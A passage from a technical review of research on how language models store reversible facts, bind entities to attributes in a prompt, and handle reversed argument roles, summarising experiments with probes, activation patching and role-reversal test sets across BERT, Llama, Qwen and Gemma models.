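Kim and colleagues also changed facts in the models. They fine-tuned one layer at a time so that the model's output named, for example, a new husband for Emily. They then checked related facts, such as who the new husband's wife was and who the children's father was. The direct change succeeded in both kinds of model, but it spread to the related facts in models that could reverse facts and almost never in the others. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well changes spread, with an $R^2$ of 0.939. The study leaves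 open whether large pretrained models have this structure, since its models learned only a small and tidy world.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) is less favourable about a different remedy. It compares next-word training with two methods that let a model learn from context on both sides. The first is BERT-style masked training. The second puts a masked copy of a fact before a complete copy and trains a next-word model on the complete copy. Most training facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. The table gives the share of test facts that the models could reverse.

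| Facts | Next-word | Masked | Next-word with masked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 |

The masked model for the last two rows was BERT-large and the others were 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, so the columns differ in more than the training method.

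Success could mean that a model stored one fact it could use in both directions, or that it stored two facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues first changed the masking so that the models never had to predict A in a fact "A is B". Reversal accuracy fell to 0 percent in all three cases. If learning "A is B" had produced a fact that works in both directions, the models shouldn't have needed practice in predicting A. For the celebrities, a simpler explanation is that without such practice, the model may never have learned to produce their names as answers.

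Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared internal states at the point where the model has to answer. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. They also used a linear probe to try to distinguish the offset between a fact and its reverse from offsets between other facts. In the next-word model with masked copies, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same entity. They take this as evidence that the two directions are stored separately, but note that it doesn't rule out a nonlinear connection.

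A bilinear store would be such a case. Suppose a model held a fact as the matrix $M = a\,b^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 for the two entities. Then

$$M^\top a = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad M b = a$$

so one matrix answers both questions. But the answers are different vectors, and their offset, $b - a$, looks like the offset between any two entities. States at the point of answering probably reflect the answer, so they could be far apart even if both came from the same stored fact. The catch is that an ordinary layer multiplies its input by its weights and never by their transpose. A model that has learned to get from $a$ to $b$ in this way doesn't get the way back for free, which may be one reason why the reversal curse occurs.

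The experiment with changed facts is a more direct test than either comparison of states. If masked training produces two separate entries, changing "A is B" in one of Coda-Forno and colleagues' models should not change the answer to the reverse question.

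## Order of mention when a text states several facts

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model learned in training, but a prompt can also state new facts: "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. What does Bob eat?" To answer, the model has to keep each person paired with the right food, which is called *binding*. Swapping "apple" and "pear" changes the answer but keeps all the same words, so this is an argument swap across two sentences.

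The model's answer depends on the prompt, so the hidden states must encode the pairing somewhere. Most studies of binding go beyond probing and test whether the model uses the information they find. A common method is *activation patching*, in which researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that both members of a pair carry a matching label, a *binding ID*. Their main experiments used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters and texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. For pair number $k$, with person $e$ and country $a$, the hypothesis is

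$$h_{\text{person}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_{\text{country}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ depend on the word, and $b_E$ and $b_A$ only on the number of the pair. Asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's. Addition is enough here because each noun has its own hidden state.

To test this, they subtracted the first country's state from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries cancel out, which leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, where the pairs are numbered from zero. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's swaps the labels but not the countries. They did the same for the people. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

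| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Only two countries are possible answers, so an accuracy near zero means that the model switched to the other one. Exchanging both sets of labels is a larger edit than exchanging one, yet it restores the original answers, so the answers depend on whether the labels match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

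When Feng and Steinhardt edited the position encodings so that the two people or the two countries traded places, the answers hardly changed, so the labels are not simply token positions. The labels also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, label vectors from the same task gave 0.88, vectors from texts that list all the people before any of the countries gave 0.87, and vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. All sufficiently large models in the LLaMA and Pythia families showed this mechanism, but a different mechanism was used for one question-answering task.

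### A direction for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) report in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that labels differ from one another mainly by order of mention. They used texts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on), followed by "Box Z contains the". They collected the hidden states of the box's name in this last part and looked for the directions along which the states varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), the states lined up along one direction by the order in which the text had introduced the boxes.

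They then moved the state of the first box along that direction:

$$h^* = h + \alpha B^\top (B h + \beta v)$$

Here $B$ projects the hidden state onto the ordering subspace, $v$ is the size of a step, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the edit. In one text, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. Without the edit, the right answer for the first box is "coffee". One step made the model answer "stone", and two steps made it answer "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of the expected "coat", and four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range or skip it.

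The direction doesn't just track token position. Filler words at the start of the text push every later token back without changing the order of the boxes, and the amount of filler barely correlated with a state's place along the direction.

Another control used texts with wording like "The coffee and Box Z are scattered around", in which nothing is in any box. The order remained almost as easy to read, so the direction mostly encodes order, whether or not the text places objects in boxes. In a list with one object per box, order is enough to find the right object, because the third box goes with the third object.

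### Why position fails in the middle of a long list

Most of this evidence comes from short lists, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of 20 groups of entities and distinguished three ways to retrieve an answer. To tell these apart, they ran the model on two prompts and copied the hidden state of the last token from the second run into the first, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. In a small example, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

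| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |
| No effect of the copy | | tea |

In Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), the positional answer dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted, so the model represented the position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and help the model select the right group.

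The reflexive mechanism is needed because of the causal mask. Given "Tim loves tea" and the question "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim". But the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain information about tea, which comes later, so the model can't find the answer by searching for a name marked with "tea". It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from the later token and then follow it. Accordingly, the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first entity in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last.

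A pointer to "pie" would produce the same answer as a copy of the word "pie". To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer, "cod", didn't occur in the first prompt. Copying the state at the original layer no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, but copying it one layer later did. Evidently, the state at the original layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt, and the word itself appeared only in the next layer.

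They combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights also depend on the group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the formula's answer probabilities agreed with Gemma's at 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a version in which position alone picks out exactly one group. That version is a weak opponent, since treating all groups as equally likely scored 0.50. Position alone with the bell curve reached 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. So most of the improvement comes from allowing position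 to be vague, and the rest from the other two mechanisms.

Order and word identity also appear separately inside individual attention heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the part of the match between a query $q$ and a key $k$ that depends on order, by comparing boxes in the right place in the list with all the others:

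$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{same order}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{different order}]$$

The main directions of this matrix span the subspace in which order affects attention. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), this subspace usually had two or three dimensions. A similar comparison for the object's identity gave a subspace of nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then took the part of each key that lies in one of these subspaces and swapped it between the correct box and another box. Swapping either part moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the attention scores remained unexplained, so these heads also respond to something else.

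### Fact addresses

The order of mention might have a different code in every text, or the same one in all of them. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested this on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the question. The hypothesis is that for a text $C$ and a question $q$,

$$h(C, q) = c_C + a_{p(q)} + \varepsilon$$

where $c_C$ is an offset that depends on the text, $p(q)$ is the place in the text of the fact that the question asks about, and $\varepsilon$ is an error. The vector $a_p$ is the *fact address*. The first fact has the same address $a_1$ in every text, the second has $a_2$, and so on. The address contains nothing about apples or pears, which the model still has to look up.

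Two questions about the same text share the offset, so the difference between their hidden states should be $a_2 - a_1$ whatever the names are. If the two facts swap places, the same questions should give the opposite vector. Zhou averaged such differences over many texts to get an *ordinal vector*, then added it to the hidden state in new texts with four facts. In a text that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", adding the "first to second" vector to the hidden state for the question about Petra should produce "amaranth".

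| | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Gemma 3 (4B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the ordinal vector, new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine after the facts change places | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Ordinal vector selects the designated fact | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Replacing the whole state selects it | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

Random vectors of the same length selected the designated fact in at most 0.01 percent of cases. The last row shows the upper limit, obtained by replacing the full state with one from the same text and the question that the edit is meant to imitate. This state therefore includes whatever is specific to that text. The shared vector achieves most of the effect of full replacement in Qwen but well under half in Llama, so much of what selects a fact in Llama must be specific to the text or lie outside this vector.

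The addresses account for 66 percent of the variation between questions about the same text in Qwen, 29 percent in Gemma and 49 percent in Llama. Grouping the states by the person in the question explained none of it, but that comparison was unfair because every text had different names. Zhou therefore repeated it using the same names in every text but changing their order. In the first layer, the person in the question explained over 90 percent of the variation. By the layers used for the edits, the person explained almost nothing, while the fact address, which is the fact's place in the list, explained 64, 22 and 44 percent in the same three models.

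In these texts, the second fact also contains the second name, so Zhou separated the order of facts from the order of names by giving one fact two subjects: "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but is in the second fact. When the two orders differed, the hidden state was closer to the address for the order of facts in 99.2 percent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 percent in both Gemma and Llama. In the edits, vectors chosen by the order of facts produced the predicted answer in 65.3, 34.0 and 12.1 percent of cases, and vectors chosen by the order of names never did. Zhou also put filler text between the facts to separate order from token distance, and the answers followed order much more often.

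Position may become vague in the middle of a long list because of how the addresses are spaced. In lists of eight facts, later addresses lie closer together. The distance between the last two was 0.44, 0.13 and 0.25 times that between the first two in Qwen, Gemma and Llama, respectively. If the model reads out the nearest address, small errors will more often lead to the wrong one where addresses are close together. Within each model, an address's distance from its nearest neighbour predicted how often the ordinal vector reached it, with an $R^2$ of 0.82, and the first fact was the easiest to reach.

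Shared addresses exist only in some layers. In Gemma, on one subset of texts, the ordinal vector worked in 44.3 percent of cases at block 22 and in none at block 23. By then, the state increasingly reflects the answer itself. Copying a whole state from another text in a much later layer produced "baked apple crumble", a blend of that text's "baked trout" and the original text's "apple crumble".

Zhou also followed the addresses through the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens, exchanging the facts left the difference between two questions almost unchanged (a cosine of 0.98), as if the state encoded only the person's name. By 42 billion tokens, the cosine was −0.61, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly. Next-word prediction produced the code without any later training to follow instructions.

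### Several facts about each entity

A text may give several facts about each person, for example that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. A single list position is then a less obvious code. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) gives each answer two numbers, which are the positions of its entity and its relation in the order the text introduces them. Berlin belongs to the second entity, Jose, and the second relation, living in a city. In the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, a linear map with two to five dimensions recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the hidden state of the city's name. Plotted along the two main directions, the states formed a rough grid with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

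Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use the grid by asking questions like "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" and moving the state of "Berlin" across the plane. The score for "Berlin" as an answer was highest within its own cell and fell as the state moved away. Shifting the relation number in the example ("Perm") made the model favour the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the states within the grid's subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while the same disturbance in a random subspace had little effect.

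The grid's relation coordinate reflects meaning as well as order. When a text stated that Bob works as one thing, serves as another, hates being a third and dislikes being a fourth, the states for the two jobs he holds were similar to each other, and so were the states for the two he dislikes.

If the addresses formed a perfect grid, the vector for changing both person and relation would equal the sum of the vectors for changing each one. Zhou tested this on texts with four facts: what Alice eats, what Alice carries, what Bob eats and what Bob carries. Qwen selected the designated answer in 68.5 percent of cases with a vector for changing both, but in only 43.8 percent with the sum of the two separate vectors. Unevenly spaced addresses would have this effect. Suppose the four addresses lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 4. Starting from 0, changing the relation moves the state by 1 and changing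 the person moves it by 2, but changing both moves it by 4 instead of their sum, 3.

The two results are compatible. In Zhou's experiment, the sum still pointed in nearly the same direction as the joint vector, with a cosine of 0.88, so a grid is a fair approximation. The studies also measured different tokens: one used the answer word in the text, and the other used the last token of the prompt.

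### A shared component that ignores the pairing

Not every component that transfers between texts records who has what. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, used facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" in three small models. Let $a$ be +1 or −1 for Lina's colour, $b$ for Niko's, and $r$ for which of them the question is about. The hidden state then splits into

$$h = \mu + aA + bB + rR + ab\,I_{AB} + ar\,I_{AR} + br\,I_{BR} + abr\,I_{ABR}$$

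The part of the state that depends on $ab$ was mostly the same whichever entity the question was about. The shared term $I_{AB}$ made up 94 percent of the combined squared length of $I_{AB}$ and $I_{ABR}$ in GPT-2 Small, 87 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 82 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. A single axis fitted on some names captured 80 to 89 percent of the shared term for new names.

Shu calls this a relational background, but it encodes only whether the two colours match, which is the exclusive-or from the discussion of probes. If Lina is red and Niko is blue, $ab$ is −1, and it is still −1 if they swap colours. Information about who has which colour has to come from other terms, such as $aA$ and $bB$.

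The component influences the output, but not in a consistent direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, strengthening it by the same amount in two sets of prompts favoured the correct answer when the answers were "orange" and "purple", but disfavoured it when they were "red" and "blue". The shifts were tiny, about 0.003 and 0.002 respectively in the model's raw scores, though both were statistically reliable.

### Beyond fixed templates

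Nearly all these texts come from templates that state the facts one after another. Zhou also wrote short paragraphs with varied wording ("For lunch, Petra had the buckwheat") and unrelated sentences between the facts. The ordinal vectors computed from lists selected the designated fact in 80.5, 52.2 and 29.3 percent of cases in Qwen, Gemma and Llama when the facts appeared as lists, but in 44.5, 42.4 and 14.0 percent when the same facts appeared in paragraphs. Vectors computed from paragraphs did no better on paragraphs. The models answered almost all the unedited questions correctly, so in prose they must rely more on something other than the shared vector.

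Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups in their lists. Their account held up well at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the text, except for the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. Dai and colleagues (2026) found the grid in a collection of real documents only when the passages resembled the texts used to fit the map.

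### What an order code implies for roles

A model can answer "What does Bob eat?" without representing agents or patients. It only has to find the fact that mentions Bob and pick the one word there that names a food. The same is true of lists that pair boxes with their contents or people with countries. High accuracy on such lists shows that the model keeps the facts apart, but not that it represents who does what to whom within each one.

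Zhou removed this help by using facts about two people: "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank." The questions had the form "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?", and the verbs also included "trusts", "helps", "visits" and "pays". These two questions led to different states even though both concern the first fact, so the order of facts isn't the whole code. A separate average for each combination of fact and *argument slot* (which of the two people the question asks for) explained much of the variation in new texts, with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.82 in Qwen, 0.65 in Gemma and 0.70 in Llama. The person named in the question explained none of this variation.

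The models also use the slot. Adding the vector for a change of slot to "Whom does Alice love?" should change the answer from "Bob" to "Alice". Such edits worked in 52, 65 and 34 percent of cases, while adding random vectors worked in at most 1.7 percent. The slot vectors for different verbs were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.77 to 0.88, so the encoding is not specific to "love" or "pay".

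It could be a code for something like agent and patient. But in these active sentences, the one who loves is also the subject and the first noun, and the two kinds of question differ in wording. "Bob is loved by Alice" would separate some of these possibilities, because the answer to "Whom does Alice love?" would then be the first noun. Word order may matter here, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the mechanism their models relied on depended on whether the answer came first or last in its group.

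Each person also appears only once in these texts. A model could therefore find the sentence that contains the name in the question and answer with the other person, without knowing who loves whom. This shortcut fails for "Alice loves Bob. Bob loves Carol. Whom does Bob love?" Two sentences contain Bob, and only the direction of the relation determines whether the answer is Alice or Carol. In a closely related case, an entity moves from one side of a relation to the other. Dai and colleagues (2026) list how a model assigns its numbers in that case as an open question.

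## Tests of the model's predictions when roles are reversed

Reversing the roles in a sentence helps show whether a model's answers rely on shortcuts. If a model can distinguish who acted from who was acted on, its predictions should change when the two nouns swap places.

Tests of a model's predictions need no probe. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, prefer them because a probe is a trained classifier, which adds a second set of parameters to interpret. But to predict "served" after "which customer the waitress had", a model has to identify the waitress as the agent, encode the fact that waitresses serve customers, and use both to predict the next word. A model may therefore encode the roles and still predict the wrong verb, because the prediction depends on more than roles.

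Correct predictions can mislead too. "The teacher bought the laptop" is more plausible than "The laptop bought the teacher", but a model can get this right just by assigning higher probability to living things as the subject of "bought". According to Lee, Nair and Feldman's review of earlier work in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, the models in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) distinguished plausible from implausible events only when one participant was animate and the other wasn't. Pairs of people, such as a nanny and a boy, remove this cue.

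### The waitress and the customer

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, adapted 88 sentences from a brain study that Chow and colleagues published in 2016. The resulting test, ROLE-88, consists of pairs of unfinished sentences. In one pair, the owner of a restaurant has forgotten either

- which customer the waitress had ... or
- which waitress the customer had ...

"Served" is a good completion only for the first sentence. Ettinger put a mask token at the end of each sentence and compared BERT's predictions with the words people had written there. The table gives percentages.

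| Measure | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| People's top answer is the model's first choice | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| People's top answer is among the model's first five | 27.3 | 37.5 |
| The same, with a generic word for the object | 26.1 | 18.2 |
| The same, with a generic word for the subject | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Good completion more probable than the role-reversed one | 75.0 | 86.4 |
| The same, by a margin of more than 0.01 | 31.8 | 43.2 |

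BERT-base lost little accuracy when a generic word replaced one of the nouns, so it probably relied mostly on a single noun. BERT-large lost roughly half its accuracy, so it evidently used both.

The accuracies measure agreement with the word people chose most often, and people often disagreed. Even on the sentences where they agreed most, BERT-large ranked their answer in its top five only 52.9 percent of the time. The waitress pair shows how a model can distinguish two role assignments and still answer badly. Both models ranked "served" first in both sentences, but BERT-large gave it a probability 0.6 higher in the sentence where it was correct, and BERT-base 0.37 higher. Ettinger concludes that the models can tell the word orders apart but are weak in their knowledge of events or of what the roles imply.

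The last row of the table may understate BERT's sensitivity because the margin is an absolute difference in probability. If a verb's probability fell from 0.008 to 0.0001 when the roles were reversed, the verb would become 80 times less likely, but the drop would still be too small to meet the threshold. Meeting the threshold therefore depends partly on how predictable the verb was before the reversal.

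### What people do in the first half second

Whether BERT falls short of people depends on which human measure it is compared with. When people filled the gaps without time pressure, the share who chose a given verb was on average 0.233 higher in the right sentence than in the reversed one. But Chow and colleagues also recorded the *N400*, an electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and reflects how strongly the reader expected it. For verbs like "served", the N400 was similar in both sentences. People seem to base their earliest expectations on which participants the sentence mentions, and to take the roles into account later.

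Lee, Nair and Feldman compared seven models with this early response. They used three kinds of change:

| Change | Plausible | Implausible | Early human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments swapped | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | weak |
| Verb form changed | the hearty meal was devoured | the hearty meal was devouring | weak |
| One noun replaced | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | strong |

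They measured each model's response by *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. When the verb stays the same, the difference between the two contexts is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{verb} \mid \text{implausible}) + \log_2 P(\text{verb} \mid \text{plausible}) = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{verb} \mid \text{plausible})}{P(\text{verb} \mid \text{implausible})}$$

One bit means that the verb is twice as probable in the plausible context. Because the measure is based on a ratio, the verb that missed Ettinger's threshold would score more than six bits.

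Swapping the arguments had a smaller effect than replacing a noun, as in people, and had no effect in the smallest GPT-2. But changing the verb form had the largest effect in every model, whereas people's early response to it is weak. People seem to handle the two role changes by a common mechanism, and Lee, Nair and Feldman infer that the models don't. The changed-verb items are a poor test of roles, however, because they compare two different words after the same context. A model could show the effect just because "meal was devoured" is a more common phrase than "meal was devouring".

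The same study trained linear probes to predict from the verb's hidden state whether the verb was plausible. It kept both versions of each sentence together in either the training or the test data. On swapped arguments, probe accuracy was near chance for the smallest GPT-2, about 70 percent for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and about 90 percent for RoBERTa-large. Accuracy fell to about 70 percent in RoBERTa's final layers, so some of this information may never reach the output. For GPT-2, the probe and surprisal also depend on different hidden states. The model predicts the verb from the state at the token before it, while the probe uses the state at the verb. The state at "served" could therefore encode that the verb is odd even if GPT-2 had not predicted a different one.

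Lee, Nair and Feldman looked in two models for the attention head with the strongest link from the verb to its subject. In the smallest GPT-2, this head gave the subject a weight of 0.53 and the object 0.18. When the roles were reversed, it still attended mostly to the subject, with weights of 0.53 and 0.19. RoBERTa-large separated the two nouns even more clearly. The researchers take this as a sign that the models represent the roles accurately but have trouble using them to judge the verb. That may be right, but in sentences like "which customer the waitress served", the subject is also the closest noun before the verb. A head that attended to the nearest preceding noun would produce the same weights without representing any roles.

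### New nouns in familiar constructions

The words "waitress" and "customer" appear many times in models' training data. To test whether models have learned more general rules, researchers can train them on an invented word in one construction and test them on it in others. Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022), in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, used two invented nouns, "thax" for things given and "ricket" for recipients. They froze all the weights of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT except the embeddings of these two words, which they trained on a handful of sentences like "I gave the ricket a box".

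The researchers then masked the nouns in other constructions and checked which invented word was more probable in each gap. After training on "gave the ricket a box", BERT was right every time in passives ("A ricket was given the thax") and in sentences with "to" ("gave the thax to the ricket"). After training on sentences with "to", it scored at least 95 percent in every new construction. The other two models did nearly as well in most cases, but DistilBERT placed recipients correctly only 62.5 percent of the time in one construction. A fixed-position rule couldn't produce these results, because the recipient comes first in some of the sentences and last in others.

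A rule about meaning could explain the results. Recipients are usually people and gifts are usually things, so a model that classed "ricket" with the people could rely on what it already knew about each construction separately. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) found signs of this in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* They taught the same three models one noun for what someone sprays or loads and another for where it goes, then tested the nouns in 78 constructions, including questions and clefts. The models were 81 to 89 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The embedding of the first noun had moved close to words for substances, so the models could treat it much like "paint".

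### A new verb

To block this strategy, Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blorked". They chose six nouns as its subjects and six as its objects, none of which the model had clearly preferred in either position. The models learned from sentences of the form "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]". The researchers then tested whether each noun was more probable in the right position than in the wrong one. In the table, "subject" and "object" refer to roles in the active sentence, so the subject is always the one who blorks.

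| Test sentences | RoBERTa | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as in training | 79.2 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Active, subject first | 66.7 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| Active, object first ("Which [object] has the [subject] blorked?") | 53.6 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| Passive, subject first ("Which [subject] was the [object] blorked by?") | 44.8 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Passive, object first ("The [object] was blorked by the [subject]") | 39.5 | 55.7 | 39.9 |

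Five more versions of BERT, pretrained from different random starting weights, scored 21.4 to 43.6 percent on the last type. Scores below 50 percent mean that the models tended to swap the two nouns. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a template based on linear order, in which the noun before the verb blorks the noun after it. When both nouns come before the verb, the template doesn't apply and the scores are close to chance.

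The models might instead have treated "blork" as a verb with no passive, like "cost". BERT-style models treat "cost" similarly, and Wilson and colleagues accept that the results on passives therefore fit either explanation. The third row is better evidence, because they know of no verb that rules out questions about its object.

The earlier work did not test people, but *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports a similar experiment that did. People were about equally accurate on active and passive sentences with the made-up verb "blorked", while the small language models in the study did reliably worse on passives. Some participants guessed a meaning for the verb, but they generalised no more reliably than the rest.

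These failures concern how a model uses a word it has learned through changes to its weights. In this respect they resemble the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) confirms that training on "husband" facts alone left accuracy on the reverse questions at zero. The failures don't show that a model would misread "The dog was blorked by the child" in a prompt, where it could use the passive marking and wouldn't need to know which nouns the verb prefers.

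### Direction in relation classifiers

*Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called Relation Direction Recognition. A classifier receives a sentence such as "Jack is the father of Jackson", with one name marked as entity 1 and the other as entity 2, and has to name the relation and its direction. If Jack is entity 1, the correct answer is father to child, from 1 to 2. Lyu and colleagues also made a copy of the test set in which they swapped the markers but kept the words the same, which reverses the direction in the correct answer.

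BERT was fine-tuned on the ordinary training set, which contains nine directed relations. One design based its answer on the [CLS] token, and another on the hidden states at the two entity markers.

| Classifier | F1, original markers | F1, exchanged markers | Both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], BERT-base | 81.27 | 7.66 | 3.27 |
| [CLS], BERT-large | 89.00 | 15.96 | 12.95 |
| Entity markers, BERT-base | 86.46 | 40.38 | 33.94 |
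| Entity markers, BERT-large | 89.23 | 61.39 | 57.36 |
| [CLS], BERT-base, trained on both versions | 87.85 | 87.58 | 87.72 |

Among the sentences that the first classifier got right with the original markers, it gave the same answer in 79 percent of cases after the markers were swapped. This is probably because entity 1 comes first in the ordinary data, so the classifier can ignore which name has which label. It can learn that "is the father of" means "1 to 2" and "was caused by" means "2 to 1". Such a classifier might represent that Jack is the father and still fail the test. The problem almost disappeared once the training data included swapped markers. The low scores therefore reflect the training data and are weak evidence about what BERT encodes. Because fine-tuning changed the model's weights, the high scores are also weak evidence about what it learned in pretraining.

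### Inverse relations in prompts

Current models can answer a question about direction without fine-tuning. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) tested five open models of up to 8 billion parameters with multiple-choice questions about 5,457 sentences from two collections, FewRel and TekGen. The options were a relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation, and each question was asked in both directions.

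On FewRel, average scores were 35.0 in one direction and 54.1 in the other, a statistically significant difference. On TekGen they were 56.4 and 54.6, which is not significant. Efeoglu and Paschke conclude that the effect of direction depends on the dataset. But when they compared the two directions for each model and relation separately and ignored the sign, the average gap was 30.0 points on FewRel and 43.1 on TekGen. This suggests that direction mattered at least as much on TekGen, but the differences cancelled out in the overall average because some relations were easier one way and some the other.

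The answer key is a more serious problem. For a sentence that mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the key gives "child" as the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr". However, some versions of the prompt define "father" as the male parent of the subject, so if Aage is the subject, the answer should be "father". When the prompt gave no definitions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.92 and 2.72 on FewRel in the two directions, while guessing among three options would score around 33. A model that couldn't tell the directions apart wouldn't do so badly. Qwen may have consistently chosen the inverse relation because it reversed "from" and "to", or the scoring may have missed its answers. Either way, these scores aren't evidence that the model confuses parents with children.

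*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) uses a simpler format than multiple choice. It gives a model a statement like "The son of Michael is John" and the beginning "The father of John is", then compares the probabilities of the right name and a wrong one. Small models tended to assign the wrong name a higher probability. The fact is in the prompt, so a failure to recall it from training does not explain the error.

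### Models of 2025 and 2026

BERT's scores on ROLE-88 are for models from 2018. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, tested eight recent open models on who does what to whom in six languages. The models accept both images and text, but one part of the study used only sentences. A typical English item describes a person in blue who "is pushed by" a person in red, and the model has to choose who is pushing. Both participants are people, so neither animacy nor plausibility reveals the answer, and the patient always comes first. The table gives accuracy on these sentences. The last number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters, except for MiniCPM-V-4.5.

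| Model | English | Lowest of the six languages |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.4 | 1.4 (Turkish) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7 | 16.7 (English) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.4 | 36.4 (English) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77.3 | 36.4 (Turkish) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5 | 70.8 (Japanese) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 36.4 (German) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100 | 100 |

Two of the larger models made no errors in any language, and Abtahi and Maksud report generally high scores for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The strongest models thus no longer have trouble with reversed roles in simple sentences. Each score is based on only 22 or 24 different sentences, but 16.7 percent is too low to be the result of guessing, so Qwen3-VL-8B must have named the first person mentioned in most of the English passives. It made no errors in Japanese, Turkish or Korean. The models also had to answer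 A or B immediately, without written reasoning.

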